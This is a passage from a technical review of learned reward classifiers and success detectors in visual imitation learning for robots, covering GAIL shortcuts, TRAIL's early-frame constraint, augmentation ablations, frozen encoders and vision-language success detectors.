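The baseline was a slightly improved version of GAIL. Żołna and colleagues restarted an episode whenever the discriminator's score stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so that the policy's successful lifts would not fill the discriminator's set of failures. TRAIL used the same early stopping and added its constraint on early frames. The table gives approximate figures for the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training.

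| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with two distractors | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with two distractors | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With only the red block on the table, augmentation added about 50 points to the baseline and made little difference to TRAIL. With the distractors, augmentation raised the baseline only from 5 to 30, and TRAIL reached only 10 without augmentation but 180 with it.

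The discriminator may have contributed less to even the baseline's 115 points without augmentation than that score suggests. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every image from the policy a reward of 0. This reward can't distinguish the policy's better attempts from its worse ones. On plain lifting, policies trained on it still scored around 80 points, roughly half of TRAIL's score, probably because the learning algorithm also trained on stored demonstrations, which carried the reward of 1. With the distractors, the same rule led to scores below 5. The unaugmented baseline scored only about 5 with the distractors, so its discriminator was hardly more useful than a reward that ignores what the policy does.

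### How the discriminator recognised the demonstrations

The baseline discriminator separated expert images from policy images perfectly in the scene with distractors by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. If the images distinguish 30 positions along each side of the workspace, each block has 900 possible positions, and the two distractors together have 810,000 arrangements. The demonstrations contain at most 100 of these, so a new episode will almost never repeat one. A network that has memorised those 100 arrangements can label any other arrangement as the policy's without using any information about the red block.

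A control experiment supports this explanation. Żołna and colleagues started the policy's training episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer revealed whether an episode came from the policy or a demonstration. The baseline did much better with this change. Evaluation still used the usual random positions, so the improvement did not come from an easier test.

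"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" (TRAIL) also tests the discriminators on 25 extra demonstrations kept out of training. The baseline's scores for the training demonstrations rose towards 1, while its scores for the new ones fell below 0.5, so it classified a person's successful lifts as the policy's. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores throughout training. Anyone who trains a discriminator can run this check by recording a few more demonstrations, and here it revealed a fault that could not be seen from the accuracy on training images.

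This failure is the reverse of exploitation, because the discriminator scored everything the policy did as a failure, good attempts included. The policy had no easy way to raise its reward, because it did not choose where the blocks started. Żołna and colleagues computed the reward from the discriminator's output D as

R = −log(1 − D).

If D is 0.001 for a bad attempt and 0.002 for a good one, the rewards differ by only about 0.001, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The comparison with and without augmentation therefore tests whether augmentation keeps the reward informative, not whether it makes false positives harder to find.

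Changing the colour of the gripper had a similar effect to adding blocks. Żołna and colleagues gave the expert's gripper a different shade from the policy's, as could happen if a real robot got scratched after the demonstrations were recorded. TRAIL solved the task and did better than the expert, but the baseline got worse at lifting, even though its augmentation included random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. These changes may have failed because they apply to the whole image, so a dark gripper is still darker than a light one would be against the same table. Recolouring only the gripper would have targeted the shortcut directly, but the engineer would have had to know about the shortcut first.

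Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall in Orsini and colleagues' study of discriminators, which did not use camera images. Here it performed slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when distractors were present. These results are compatible because limiting how steeply a discriminator's output changes can steady its training, but even a fairly smooth function can distinguish images in which a block has moved by several centimetres.

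### Removing the shortcut with early frames

TRAIL's constraint prevents the discriminator from distinguishing the expert's first frames from the policy's. In the lifting task, the red block is still on the table in both sets of frames, so the discriminator could separate them only by irrelevant features, such as the blue block's position or the gripper's colour.

Each update of the discriminator begins in the ordinary way, with a batch of expert images s_E and a batch of policy images s_A from all stages of their runs. The usual GAIL objective for these batches is

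G(s_E, s_A) = Σ [log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A))],

which is higher the better the discriminator separates them. The algorithm then draws two further batches, ŝ_E and ŝ_A, only from the first ten frames of expert and policy runs. It measures the discriminator's accuracy on these early frames by averaging the share of expert frames that score at least one half and the share of policy frames that score below one half. The discriminator finally takes a step to increase

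L = G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A),

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the accuracy on early frames is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the discriminator correctly labels 90% of the early expert frames and 80% of the early policy frames. Its accuracy is 0.85, so the second term is active and the update makes the discriminator worse at telling the early frames apart. When the accuracy has dropped to, say, 0.48, the term disappears and only the ordinary objective remains. Without this switch, the discriminator could keep increasing L by confidently mislabelling the early frames, and it would still be using the block positions to do so.

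The distractors mostly stay in place throughout the run, so a network that stops using their positions in the early frames will probably stop using them later too. The network can still use the height of the red block without being penalised, because in the early frames that height is the same for the expert and the policy.

Żołna and colleagues say only that augmentation prevents overfitting, but their set-up suggests why the constraint needs it when there are distractors. One hundred demonstrations contain just 1,000 early expert frames. A network that can memorise images could satisfy the constraint by learning arbitrary scores for those frames, while still relying on the blocks in all the others. Augmentation makes it harder to treat the early frames as special cases, because every frame appears in many altered versions.

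Żołna and colleagues found that using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks. Performance declined gradually beyond that, presumably because later frames begin to show real progress. Ten frames correspond to one second of the Sawyer arm's movement. They also tried frames from a policy that moved at random in both the expert's and the learner's set-up. On the hardest version of lifting, which had both distractors and a changed gripper, these worked about as well as early frames, while GAIL made no progress. Early frames have the practical advantage of requiring no extra recording.

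TRAIL reached the expert's level on four further tasks with no deliberately added shortcuts: lifting and stacking blocks with the Sawyer arm, and stacking a banana and inserting a block with a smaller Jaco arm. The baseline with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion. Reinforcement learning on the simulator's true reward solved only lifting. That reward is zero until the task is complete, whereas a discriminator's score can rise gradually and guide the policy towards completion. A flawed learned reward can therefore be more useful than a correct but sparse one.

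The constraint misses shortcuts that appear only late in a run, such as a cable that swings into view once the arm is raised, because the early frames do not contain them. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable frames may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks where irrelevant conditions change over time. They add that frames exposing some of the irrelevant differences still help.

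Other researchers have restricted the discriminator without using early frames. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) splits it into a preprocessor and a second network that gives the final score. The preprocessor converts each image into random numbers, each with its own mean and variance, and can suppress a piece of information by raising the variance of the numbers that carry it. The second network receives these numbers for several time steps, so it can still detect whether the robot is approaching its target. Żołna and colleagues tried an older method with a related aim, which trains the discriminator's features so that another network cannot use them to distinguish the expert's images from the learner's. This method did not adequately prevent shortcuts in their tasks.

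### Frozen features with random weights

A discriminator that cannot change its own image features has fewer ways to memorise a scene. Reed, Aytar and colleagues had proposed this arrangement in *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (2018), and Żołna and colleagues used two versions of it as baselines, both with a tiny discriminator. The features came from a convolutional network with random, untrained weights in the first version, and from the critic, the network that estimates future rewards for the policy, in the second.

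The version with random features performed reasonably well despite the distractors. Once Żołna and colleagues added early stopping, it was the only method besides TRAIL to beat a policy that simply copied the demonstrations. TRAIL still earned clearly higher rewards and never overfitted, so the random features weakened the shortcut without removing it. The version with the critic's features failed when distractors were present, as the ordinary discriminator had.

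This result makes it harder to credit a frozen encoder's success to its pretraining. A network with random weights has learned nothing about blocks, grippers or lifting. It passes on a scrambled version of the image, from which a tiny discriminator can't easily recover the exact arrangement of three blocks but can apparently still extract some information about progress. Part of the benefit of a frozen pretrained encoder may therefore come from the freezing alone, and measuring how much requires a comparison with a frozen encoder that has random weights. Żołna and colleagues did not test a frozen encoder pretrained on large image collections.

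Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) found the same effect in a different kind of system in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. Their classifier estimates the probability that the policy will eventually succeed, and the policy trains directly on that estimate, with no separate reward. The classifier learns from images of completed tasks instead of full demonstrations. They tested the method with images on three simulated tasks: reaching a puck in a random position, reaching an object of random size, and clearing an object off a table. In a list of failed experiments, they report that leaving the image encoder at its random initial weights often worked better than training it. It also made training much faster, so they used random encoders for their own method and all the methods they compared it with.

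Eysenbach and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and the policy shared the encoder with the classifier, so the gain may have come from either. The tasks were also visually simple. When they tried image versions of harder tasks, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, every method failed. They suspected that future success was hard to estimate from so many pixels, and suggested that better-trained image features might help. A random encoder may be good enough to locate a red puck but too crude to show whether a nail has gone in.

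The same list of failed experiments includes input noise, mixup, gradient penalties, weight decay and label smoothing (which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values). The improvements were "generally small", and Eysenbach and colleagues left all of these regularisers out to keep the method simple. Singh and colleagues had found mixup helpful for a reward classifier. One difference is that Eysenbach and colleagues' classifier trains mostly on fractional targets computed from its own prediction for the next time step, so smoothing the labels further may add little.

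Pretraining an encoder on images from the task itself has also brought little benefit. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) compared five pretraining methods across ten simulated tasks, mostly for policies that copy demonstrations. On average, pretraining beat copying without augmentation, but well-tuned augmentation alone achieved the same gain. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible, the copying policy scored 617 without augmentation and 690 with it, while the best pretrained encoder reached 687. The study also used pretrained encoders to initialise GAIL's policy and discriminator. The encoders were updated during later training, and the pretraining images came from the same simulated tasks, so the results do not show how a frozen encoder such as R3M or CLIP would perform.

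### Ablations in later work on imitation from pixels

Later researchers often removed augmentation from a complete system to measure its contribution. This shows whether the system needs augmentation, but usually not whether the discriminator does, because the policy and value networks also stop receiving augmented images. Kostrikov and colleagues had shown that these networks benefit from random shifts even when the reward is correct.

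Chen, Toyer and colleagues augmented only the discriminator's images in their GAIL experiments, because GAIL trained unreliably when they also augmented the policy's images. Turning augmentation off in such a system would isolate its effect on the discriminator. They treated the need for augmentation as already established, citing earlier work in which GAIL could not imitate reasonably well from images without it.

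In *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs*, Cheng, Shen and Tao (2021) removed random crops and spectral normalisation from their system, separately and together, and tested each version on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, standing on one leg and running. On the pole task, the version without crops reached only about a quarter of the full system's score when the demonstrations included the expert's actions. On the harder tasks, only the system with both regularisers reached the expert's level. Spectral normalisation mattered much more here than it had for Żołna and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues had added it to counter the instability caused by training the discriminator on old as well as recent images of the policy. Their tasks also had no irrelevant blocks, and spectral normalisation cannot hide the positions of such blocks from the discriminator.

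The most detailed figures come from Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*. They trained their system with and without random crops on eight simulated tasks, with six runs for each. One version of the discriminator classified pairs of successive observations, and the other classified an observation together with the action that followed.

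| Task | Observations only, crops | Observations only, no crops | With actions, crops | With actions, no crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch | 967 | 929 | 962 | 918 |
| Finger Spin | 926 | 758 | 775 | 889 |
| Walker Stand | 961 | 729 | 893 | 765 |
| Walker Walk | 960 | 541 | 946 | 577 |
| Walker Run | 618 | 198 | 625 | 327 |
| Hopper Stand | 800 | 658 | 764 | 695 |
| Hopper Hop | 193 | 149 | 202 | 170 |
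| Quadruped Walk | 397 | 218 | 404 | 201 |

Crops improved the average in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gain was largest for the two-legged walker, whose running score tripled in the version without actions, and smallest for catching a ball in a cup. The one exception, Finger Spin with actions, probably reflects a single unlucky run. Its average of 775 has a standard deviation of 345, and five runs near 930 plus one at zero would produce almost exactly that. The same pattern would explain the average of 758 in the version without actions, which has a standard deviation of 339. Most runs on this task seem to have succeeded with or without crops.

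The experiments with random features suggest one reason why the system could still do well on some tasks without crops. In the design of Giammarino and colleagues, only the critic trains the image encoder. The discriminator uses the encoder's features but cannot change them, so it has less opportunity to learn to recognise individual demonstrations. The system also worked with very few demonstrations. On Walker Run, the version without actions scored 612 with one expert episode and 621 with 100. These scenes also have no loose objects whose positions could identify a demonstration, which probably helped.

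When the discriminator shares an encoder in this way, the designer also has to decide which networks to train on augmented images. Giammarino and colleagues crop the images for the critic, the policy and the discriminator. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) trains the encoder and critic on augmented images but gives the discriminator features of the original images. Augmentation then affects the reward only by changing which details the encoder discards. The discriminator's own layers can still respond to irrelevant details that remain in the features, because they aren't trained on the augmented images that would discourage this.

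Augmentation has not always made a large difference. *Towards Learning to Imitate from a Single Video Demonstration* (2019) reports that it improved the average policy only marginally on simulated humanoid tasks, while video from other tasks and extra training objectives for the image features helped far more. With only one demonstration, altered copies of the same movement may be a poor substitute for seeing other movements.

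Giammarino and colleagues also removed the gradient penalty from discriminators that take the simulator's physical measurements as input instead of images. With expert actions available, the score fell from 636 to 52 on Walker Run and from 871 to 152 on Cheetah Run, but only from 939 to 918 on Finger Spin. Because these discriminators used no images, visual shortcuts such as a shadow or a coloured gripper cannot explain the drops on the running tasks. A discriminator output that changes too abruptly is a separate problem, which would remain even if augmentation removed every misleading feature of the image.

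Another option is to limit how much of the image each judgement can use. The discriminator in *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* scores many small regions rather than the whole image, which ought to make it harder to memorise the arrangement of objects that are far apart. Giammarino and colleagues compared a version of this method with their own and found similar final scores on most of 13 tasks. The patch method scored lower on Walker Run (569 against 618) and higher on balancing a pole (966 against 878). But the two systems differ in much more than the use of patches, and none of the tasks had distractors, so the comparison doesn't show whether patches suppress shortcuts.

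None of these studies tests cropping and colour jitter separately in a reward classifier. Żołna and colleagues turned all their augmentations on or off together, while Cheng and colleagues and Giammarino and colleagues used only crops. We therefore can't tell from their results how much colour jitter contributes, or whether it would help when the lighting changes but harm a task that depends on colour.

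*Visual Imitation Made Easy* (2020) compares crops, colour jitter, rotation, mirror images and blanked-out patches, alone and in pairs, but for policies that copy demonstrations rather than for reward classifiers. Crops with jitter worked best for pushing, and rotation with jitter worked best for stacking. The best choices improved prediction error on recorded data by less than 1%, yet augmentation significantly raised the success rate on a real robot. Policies trained on half the data with augmentation also outperformed those trained on all of it without. If reward classifiers behave similarly, choosing an augmentation by its accuracy on recorded images could easily rule out one that would improve the robot's performance.

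## Accuracy on new scenes in recorded robot images

Testing a reward classifier by training a policy with it can take days of robot time. A quicker test is to run the trained classifier on recorded episodes with objects, clutter, cameras or robots absent from its training data, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. Researchers usually use the term "success detector" for a classifier that labels attempts as successes or failures.

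Most of these studies report balanced accuracy or AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that the detector accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, however many of the episodes are failures. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) examined a detector with a published accuracy of 80.6% and found that 79.7% of its test episodes were failures, so always answering "failure" would have been almost as accurate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. It doesn't require a cut-off score, and chance level is 0.5.

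### Painting clutter into an empty drawer

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated images could help a success detector handle clutter in *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*. They had 22,764 recorded episodes of a robot putting household objects into empty drawers. A detector can do well on these episodes by checking whether the drawer contains anything, but this method fails if the drawer already held something, such as a can of soda.

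Yu and colleagues' system, ROSIE, paints extra objects into recorded images. For each frame, a detector that accepts text descriptions outlines the open drawer, the robot arm and the object in the gripper. ROSIE removes the arm and the object from the drawer's outline to get the area it may repaint. A language model suggests what to put there, and a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, fills in the area without changing the rest of the frame, a technique called inpainting. The label carries over because the robot still does the same thing with the same object. Yu and colleagues also show that a tool that edits the whole picture from a written instruction often changes so much that the image becomes useless for training.

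Crops and colour changes could not have removed this shortcut, because they don't change whether the drawer is empty, so an object in the drawer still goes with success. If ROSIE paints a can into the drawer before the robot has placed anything, the image shows a failure with an object in the drawer, and a detector that relies on the shortcut mistakes it for a success. The engineer still has to suspect that the drawer's contents are the problem before choosing this edit.

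Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP as the detector, so its encoder was not frozen. They trained it on the original episodes, then added an equally large set with painted-in bags of chips, and finally another set of the same size with painted-in soda cans. One test set had 76 familiar episodes, in which the robot put a green bag of chips into the drawer or took it out. The other had 58 episodes with four kinds of chip bag and a drawer that already held unfamiliar items. The scores are F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of successes the detector finds, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of successes it misses.

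| Test episodes | Original images | With painted chip bags | With painted chip bags and cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (76) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar clutter (58) | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The number of errors per correctly detected success is 2(1/F1 − 1). Inpainting reduced this from about 8.5 to 1.5 in the cluttered drawers. On familiar episodes it stayed at about 1, so inpainting closed most of the gap between new and familiar scenes, although the detector was not very good even on familiar ones. F1 also counts false positives and missed successes together, but a policy can exploit only the false positives. Since each inpainted set added thousands of episodes, a fairer comparison would have included a detector trained on as many cropped or recoloured copies. Yu and colleagues did not report one, so how much better inpainting is than ordinary augmentation remains unknown.

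Most work on generative augmentation has aimed to improve policies. *GenAug* (2023), developed at the same time as ROSIE, replaces the object being handled, the distractors or the background. *Augmentron* (2026) keeps the edits consistent over time and across cameras, which frame-by-frame inpainting does not guarantee. In its experiments, clutter still hurt policy performance despite large-scale pretraining. A pretrained policy fine-tuned only on real recordings succeeded in 66.7% of trials in familiar conditions and 18.0% with unfamiliar distractors.

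*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses generative editing for a reward model, and adds edits that change the outcome. Some edits change the background, add an irrelevant object, partly hide the view or recolour something other than the target, all of which leave the outcome unchanged. Others turn a success into a failure by making the gripper close on nothing, fail to let go or handle the wrong object. In a successful recording of T frames, frame i has progress i/(T − 1). An edit that preserves the outcome keeps this value, and an edit that spoils it reverses the sign. A frame 80% of the way through is therefore labelled 0.8 if the edit adds a cup to the table and −0.8 if it puts the wrong object in the gripper. The model learns from differences between pairs of these frames.

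These edits add new kinds of failure, which crops and colour changes do not, and the network can learn from them which differences matter. On scenes with outcome-preserving edits, Xu and colleagues measured how consistently the model's predicted progress followed the order of the frames. They report that the score rose from 0.906 to 0.958 when the model was also given frames from a successful run. This comparison tests the effect of the extra frames, so it does not show how much the edits contributed.

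### A frozen encoder with different training data for the head

A frozen encoder pretrained on varied video does not guarantee that the reward will transfer to a new scene. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) kept the encoder fixed and varied the training data for the head, a small network that compares the feature vectors of two videos. Their reward takes one video of a person doing a task and one of the robot, and outputs the probability that both show the same task. The encoder was pretrained on Something-Something-V2, a collection of 220,837 short clips of people performing 174 basic actions. All versions also used random rotation and cropping of the clips during training.

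One version of the head learned only from robot videos. Other versions also learned from clips of people doing between 2 and 12 tasks, many of them unrelated to the robot's task. For the real-robot test, the robot videos showed a file cabinet, while the test scene had a toy kitchen. With robot videos alone, the robot closed the kitchen door in 5 of 20 trials, the same as with random actions. With clips from six human tasks added, it succeeded in 13. Success was lower with nine tasks (9 trials) and twelve tasks (10 trials), but with 20 trials per version, much of that difference could be chance.

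An encoder pretrained on hundreds of thousands of human videos gave no benefit in the new kitchen when its head was trained on data from only one laboratory. With a reward taken directly from a classifier of human actions, trained without robot videos, the robot closed the door in only 4 of 20 attempts.

Chen, Nair and Finn tested transfer by having the robot plan with the reward, instead of scoring labelled recordings. A separate network predicted what the camera would see after each of 100 possible action sequences, the reward scored the predicted videos, and the robot carried out one of the five best. On the real robot, a second round of sampling refined the candidates before the robot chose one. The prediction network had trained on images from the new kitchen, so a failure to adapt to it would mostly come from the reward. In simulation, where the new scenes had different colours, camera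 angles and object positions, adding human videos raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average.

The paper also reports ordinary validation accuracy, but choosing the model with the highest score would have meant choosing the worst one for a new kitchen. The version trained only on robot videos reached 99% but transferred worst, while the version with twelve human tasks reached 89%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the validation set for a model trained on human clips also contained human clips, which are harder.

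### A large pretrained model against purpose-built detectors

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as a yes-or-no question about a video, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the small gear?" They used Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to answer it. They fine-tuned all the layers that process images and kept the language layers frozen.

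Flamingo was compared with detectors that other teams had designed for each setting. For a robot arm that inserted gears into a basket and removed them, these detectors were six ResNet-18 networks, one per task. Each was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained on single frames with image augmentation. This is close to combining augmentation with a frozen pretrained encoder, except that the encoder was not frozen. Flamingo handled all six tasks with one network. The training data came from 101,789 demonstrations, filmed by a camera at the front of the basket.

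Du and colleagues then tested both on the usual view, on footage from a rear camera, and on scenes with two pegs and a board added to the basket. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the three gear sizes.

| Task and detector | Usual view | Back camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert, purpose-built | 98.5% | 60.7% | 81.9% |
| Insert, Flamingo | 95.1% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| Remove, purpose-built | 98.1% | 70.8% | 93.3% |
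| Remove, Flamingo | 84.2% | 77.3% | 83.6% |

On images from the back camera, the purpose-built detectors' accuracy fell almost to chance for two of the three gear-insertion tasks. Cropping and colour changes cannot show a basket from behind, so augmentation had not prepared the detectors for that view. Flamingo's accuracy fell by about 5 to 8 points on each task.

With extra objects in the basket, Flamingo's accuracy barely changed, while that of the purpose-built detectors fell more. The detectors had started much higher, though, and were still about ten points ahead on the removal tasks. Du and colleagues suspect that Flamingo did worse at removal because it had five times more training data for insertion. The figures for the usual view are probably too high for both detectors, since that test set contained all the training episodes and only 2,076 new ones.

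These results don't show that broad pretraining made Flamingo stable, because Flamingo was also hundreds of times larger, was trained on six tasks at once and took eight frames of video as input instead of one. An engineer can use the comparison to choose a detector, but not to determine which of these differences made it work.

Changes in the instruction were harder for both detectors. Du and colleagues trained on 546,887 episodes of agents following instructions in a simulated house. On new episodes of familiar tasks, Flamingo reached 83.4% and a purpose-built detector 80.6%, close to people's roughly 88%. On unfamiliar tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training instructions mentioned only arcs and triangles, Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the purpose-built detector to 49.9%. On Ego4D, the collection of everyday videos also used to pretrain R3M, fine-tuned Flamingo reached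 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from new videos. Pretraining did not prevent severe overfitting on videos with that much variety in people, rooms and actions.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the effect of a camera change without success labels, by scoring the same simulated run from two viewpoints and measuring how much the reward changes. The reward changed by 18.5% for ReWiND, an earlier reward model, and by 3.2% for DiTaR, the model the paper introduces. A model that gave every run the same score would show no change, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

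### Success detectors in 2026

By 2026, a general-purpose vision-language model could judge robot videos well without any training on robot rewards. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show such a model a video with the statement that the robot completes a given task, and measure the probability that the model's next word is "True". Earlier methods asked the model to write a number for progress, which open models did badly. To detect success, *TOPReward* combines the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" during the video with its answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole attempt.

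They tested this on 279 episodes, 150 successes and 129 failures, all from a family of low-cost robot arms.

| Success detector | Training on robot rewards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | none | 0.965 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 0.939 |
| Robometer-4B | yes | 0.930 |
| Written progress figures (GVL) with Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 0.728 |

An AUROC of 0.965 means the detector ranks 3.5% of success-failure pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7% for Robometer. With 279 episodes, each of the top three scores has a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.015, so the gap between 0.939 and 0.930 could easily be chance. The same 8-billion-parameter model did far better with its probabilities than with its written progress figures, which is a more informative comparison.

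A model with a good AUROC can still produce raw scores that are poor probability estimates. On 150 successful episodes with the right instruction, the average log probability of "True" was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19. With instructions from other tasks, it was −5.04, or about 0.006. The scores clearly separate right from wrong instructions, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject many real successes.

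Fine-tuning still helps on the robot it was done for. *RoboJev* starts from a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, freezes its vision encoder and trains a small set of added weights in the language part on 52,598 episodes. It judges an attempt from ten frames plus the last frame of any extra cameras. The tests used 268 new runs on the SO-101, a robot in the training data, and 459 runs from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were not in the robot training data.

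| Model | SO-101, balanced accuracy | SO-101, AUROC | Unseen domains, balanced accuracy | Unseen domains, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 0.993 | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| Its starting model | 88.1% | 0.979 | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 0.987 | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 0.989 | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 0.978 | 73.9% | 0.861 |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 0.777 | 59.8% | 0.818 |

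RoboJev's accuracy falls by 17 points on unseen domains. About half of that drop is probably because those episodes are harder to judge, since the starting model, which had no robot training and saw the same images, also falls by almost 9 points. The other half is the loss of the entire 7-point gain from fine-tuning. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic saw only four frames each, so the table understates how well they could do with the same input.

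Freezing the vision encoder didn't make the specialised training carry over to unseen domains. The trade-off between accuracy on the SO-101 and accuracy on unseen domains is clearer in the smaller 4-billion-parameter versions of RoboJev, because the evaluation includes the same added weights at a quarter, half, three quarters and full strength. Between quarter and full strength, balanced accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.1% on the SO-101 but fell from 72.6% to 61.4% on unseen domains. One regulariser seemed to help the large model. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model's predictions, applied to some of the training data, AUROC on unseen domains was 0.890, compared with 0.847 without it, though each figure comes from a single training run.

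Robometer's AUROC depended heavily on the test set. It was 0.930 in the TOPReward comparison and 0.777 on the SO-101 runs, although both used low-cost arms of the same family.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested this dependence with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best of 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Five of the detectors had been fine-tuned to recognise robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they started from. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.62, compared with 0.68 for its starting model. *RoboReward* reports, however, that the fine-tuned model beat much larger general-purpose models on the paper's own benchmark. Guardian, another of the five, scored only slightly below its starting model, but only because two of the sources came from Guardian's own developers. Without those two sources, Guardian scored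 0.60 and its starting model scored 0.64.

Accuracy depended more on what a detector had to see than on the type of robot. The detectors did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is properly seated, none exceeded 0.60. The reasoning of the open model that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear, which produces false positives when the model is used as a reward.

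Cropping improved accuracy slightly when a model selected the part of each image that would show the outcome, rather than cropping at random, and the detector judged only that part. The best detector's accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with 223 wrong judgements corrected and 160 correct ones made wrong. Such a crop can enlarge a peg or remove irrelevant clutter.

### How these models differ from a small head on a frozen encoder

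A vision-language model receives the instruction along with the images, so the same network can judge both "open the drawer" and "close the drawer". A small head's input doesn't specify the task, so the head usually learns only one. The vision-language model also passes many image features to its language layers, which can combine them according to the instruction, while the head receives a single vector.

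The term "frozen" can also be misleading, because these systems differ in which weights they train. Chen, Nair and Finn froze the encoder and trained only a small head. RoboJev's vision encoder is also frozen, but its training changed how a language model with billions of parameters uses the features. Du and colleagues froze the language layers and changed the vision layers, and TOPReward changes no weights. Good results from any of these three large models are therefore weak evidence for a small head on CLIP or R3M features. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) comes closer to the small-head design and also tests its predicted rewards on separately collected runs.

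RoboJev's size also limits its speed. It takes about 0.26 seconds per attempt on an H100, a high-end data-centre chip. That is fast enough to score an episode after it ends, but too slow to score every step in real time on an arm that moves ten times a second. A small head can more easily provide a reward at each step.

### Scenes that someone thought to record

A recorded test shows whether a detector works under the changes that the test's designers included. The 58 drawer episodes are good evidence about unfamiliar objects in a drawer, and the back camera is good evidence about a new viewpoint, but neither test would reveal that a detector fails in dim light. An engineer who knows where the robot will work can test the detector fairly directly on images recorded there.

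The SO-101 set has 157 recorded failures, which limits how rare an error the test can detect. Even if a detector rejected every one of them, its true false-positive rate on failures of this kind could still be as high as about 1.9%, at 95% confidence. Thousands more recordings would lower that limit, but only for failures that arise in the same way. The policies that produced these failures had not trained on RoboJev's score, so training had not pushed them towards images that fool it.

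A detector used to choose among existing recordings operates under conditions close to these. Du and colleagues used their detectors to select successful demonstrations for a policy to copy. For inserting the large gear, Flamingo was 4 points less accurate than the purpose-built detector, but the resulting policies succeeded about equally often, 30% and 33% of the time. A planner searches somewhat more extensively for high rewards. If one candidate in a thousand receives a wrongly high reward, a search over 100 candidates will include such a candidate about one time in ten. Reinforcement learning searches more extensively still, over tens of thousands of actions.

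*RoboJev* warns that a controller could exploit errors in its reward, but its evaluation does not include training a policy. *RoboReward* reports that reward models with better accuracy on recordings also led to better policies in simulation and on a real robot. Particular errors can still become more common as policies improve. In *CriticHack* (2026), training against Robometer or RoboReward made policies succeed more often, but also made them perform the requested action on the wrong object more often.

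## Reinforcement learning on rewards computed from frozen encoders

Training a policy on a reward computed from a frozen encoder is a harder test than scoring recorded images. Most experiments of this kind compute the reward from distances between feature vectors rather than with a trained classifier, so they provide evidence about the features and only indirectly about reward classifiers.

### Turning features into a reward, with or without a head

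A head needs labelled images before it can turn features into a reward. An embedding reward doesn't. In its simplest form, the engineer photographs the finished task and rewards the robot for producing images with similar features:

r(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

Here o is the current image, g is the goal image and φ is the frozen encoder. Ma and colleagues reward the change in this quantity from one step to the next. The rewards over an episode then add up to the total reduction in distance, and a robot that stays still earns nothing.

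A goal image gives no information about how to reach the goal. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, compares the robot's whole video with an expert's. Suppose each video has T frames. The cost C of matching robot frame t to expert frame t′ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. Each robot frame has a weight of 1/T to distribute over the expert's frames, and each expert frame must receive 1/T in total. An algorithm finds (approximately) the cheapest plan μ, and the reward for robot frame t is

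r(oₜ) = −Σₜ′ C(t, t′) μ(t, t′).

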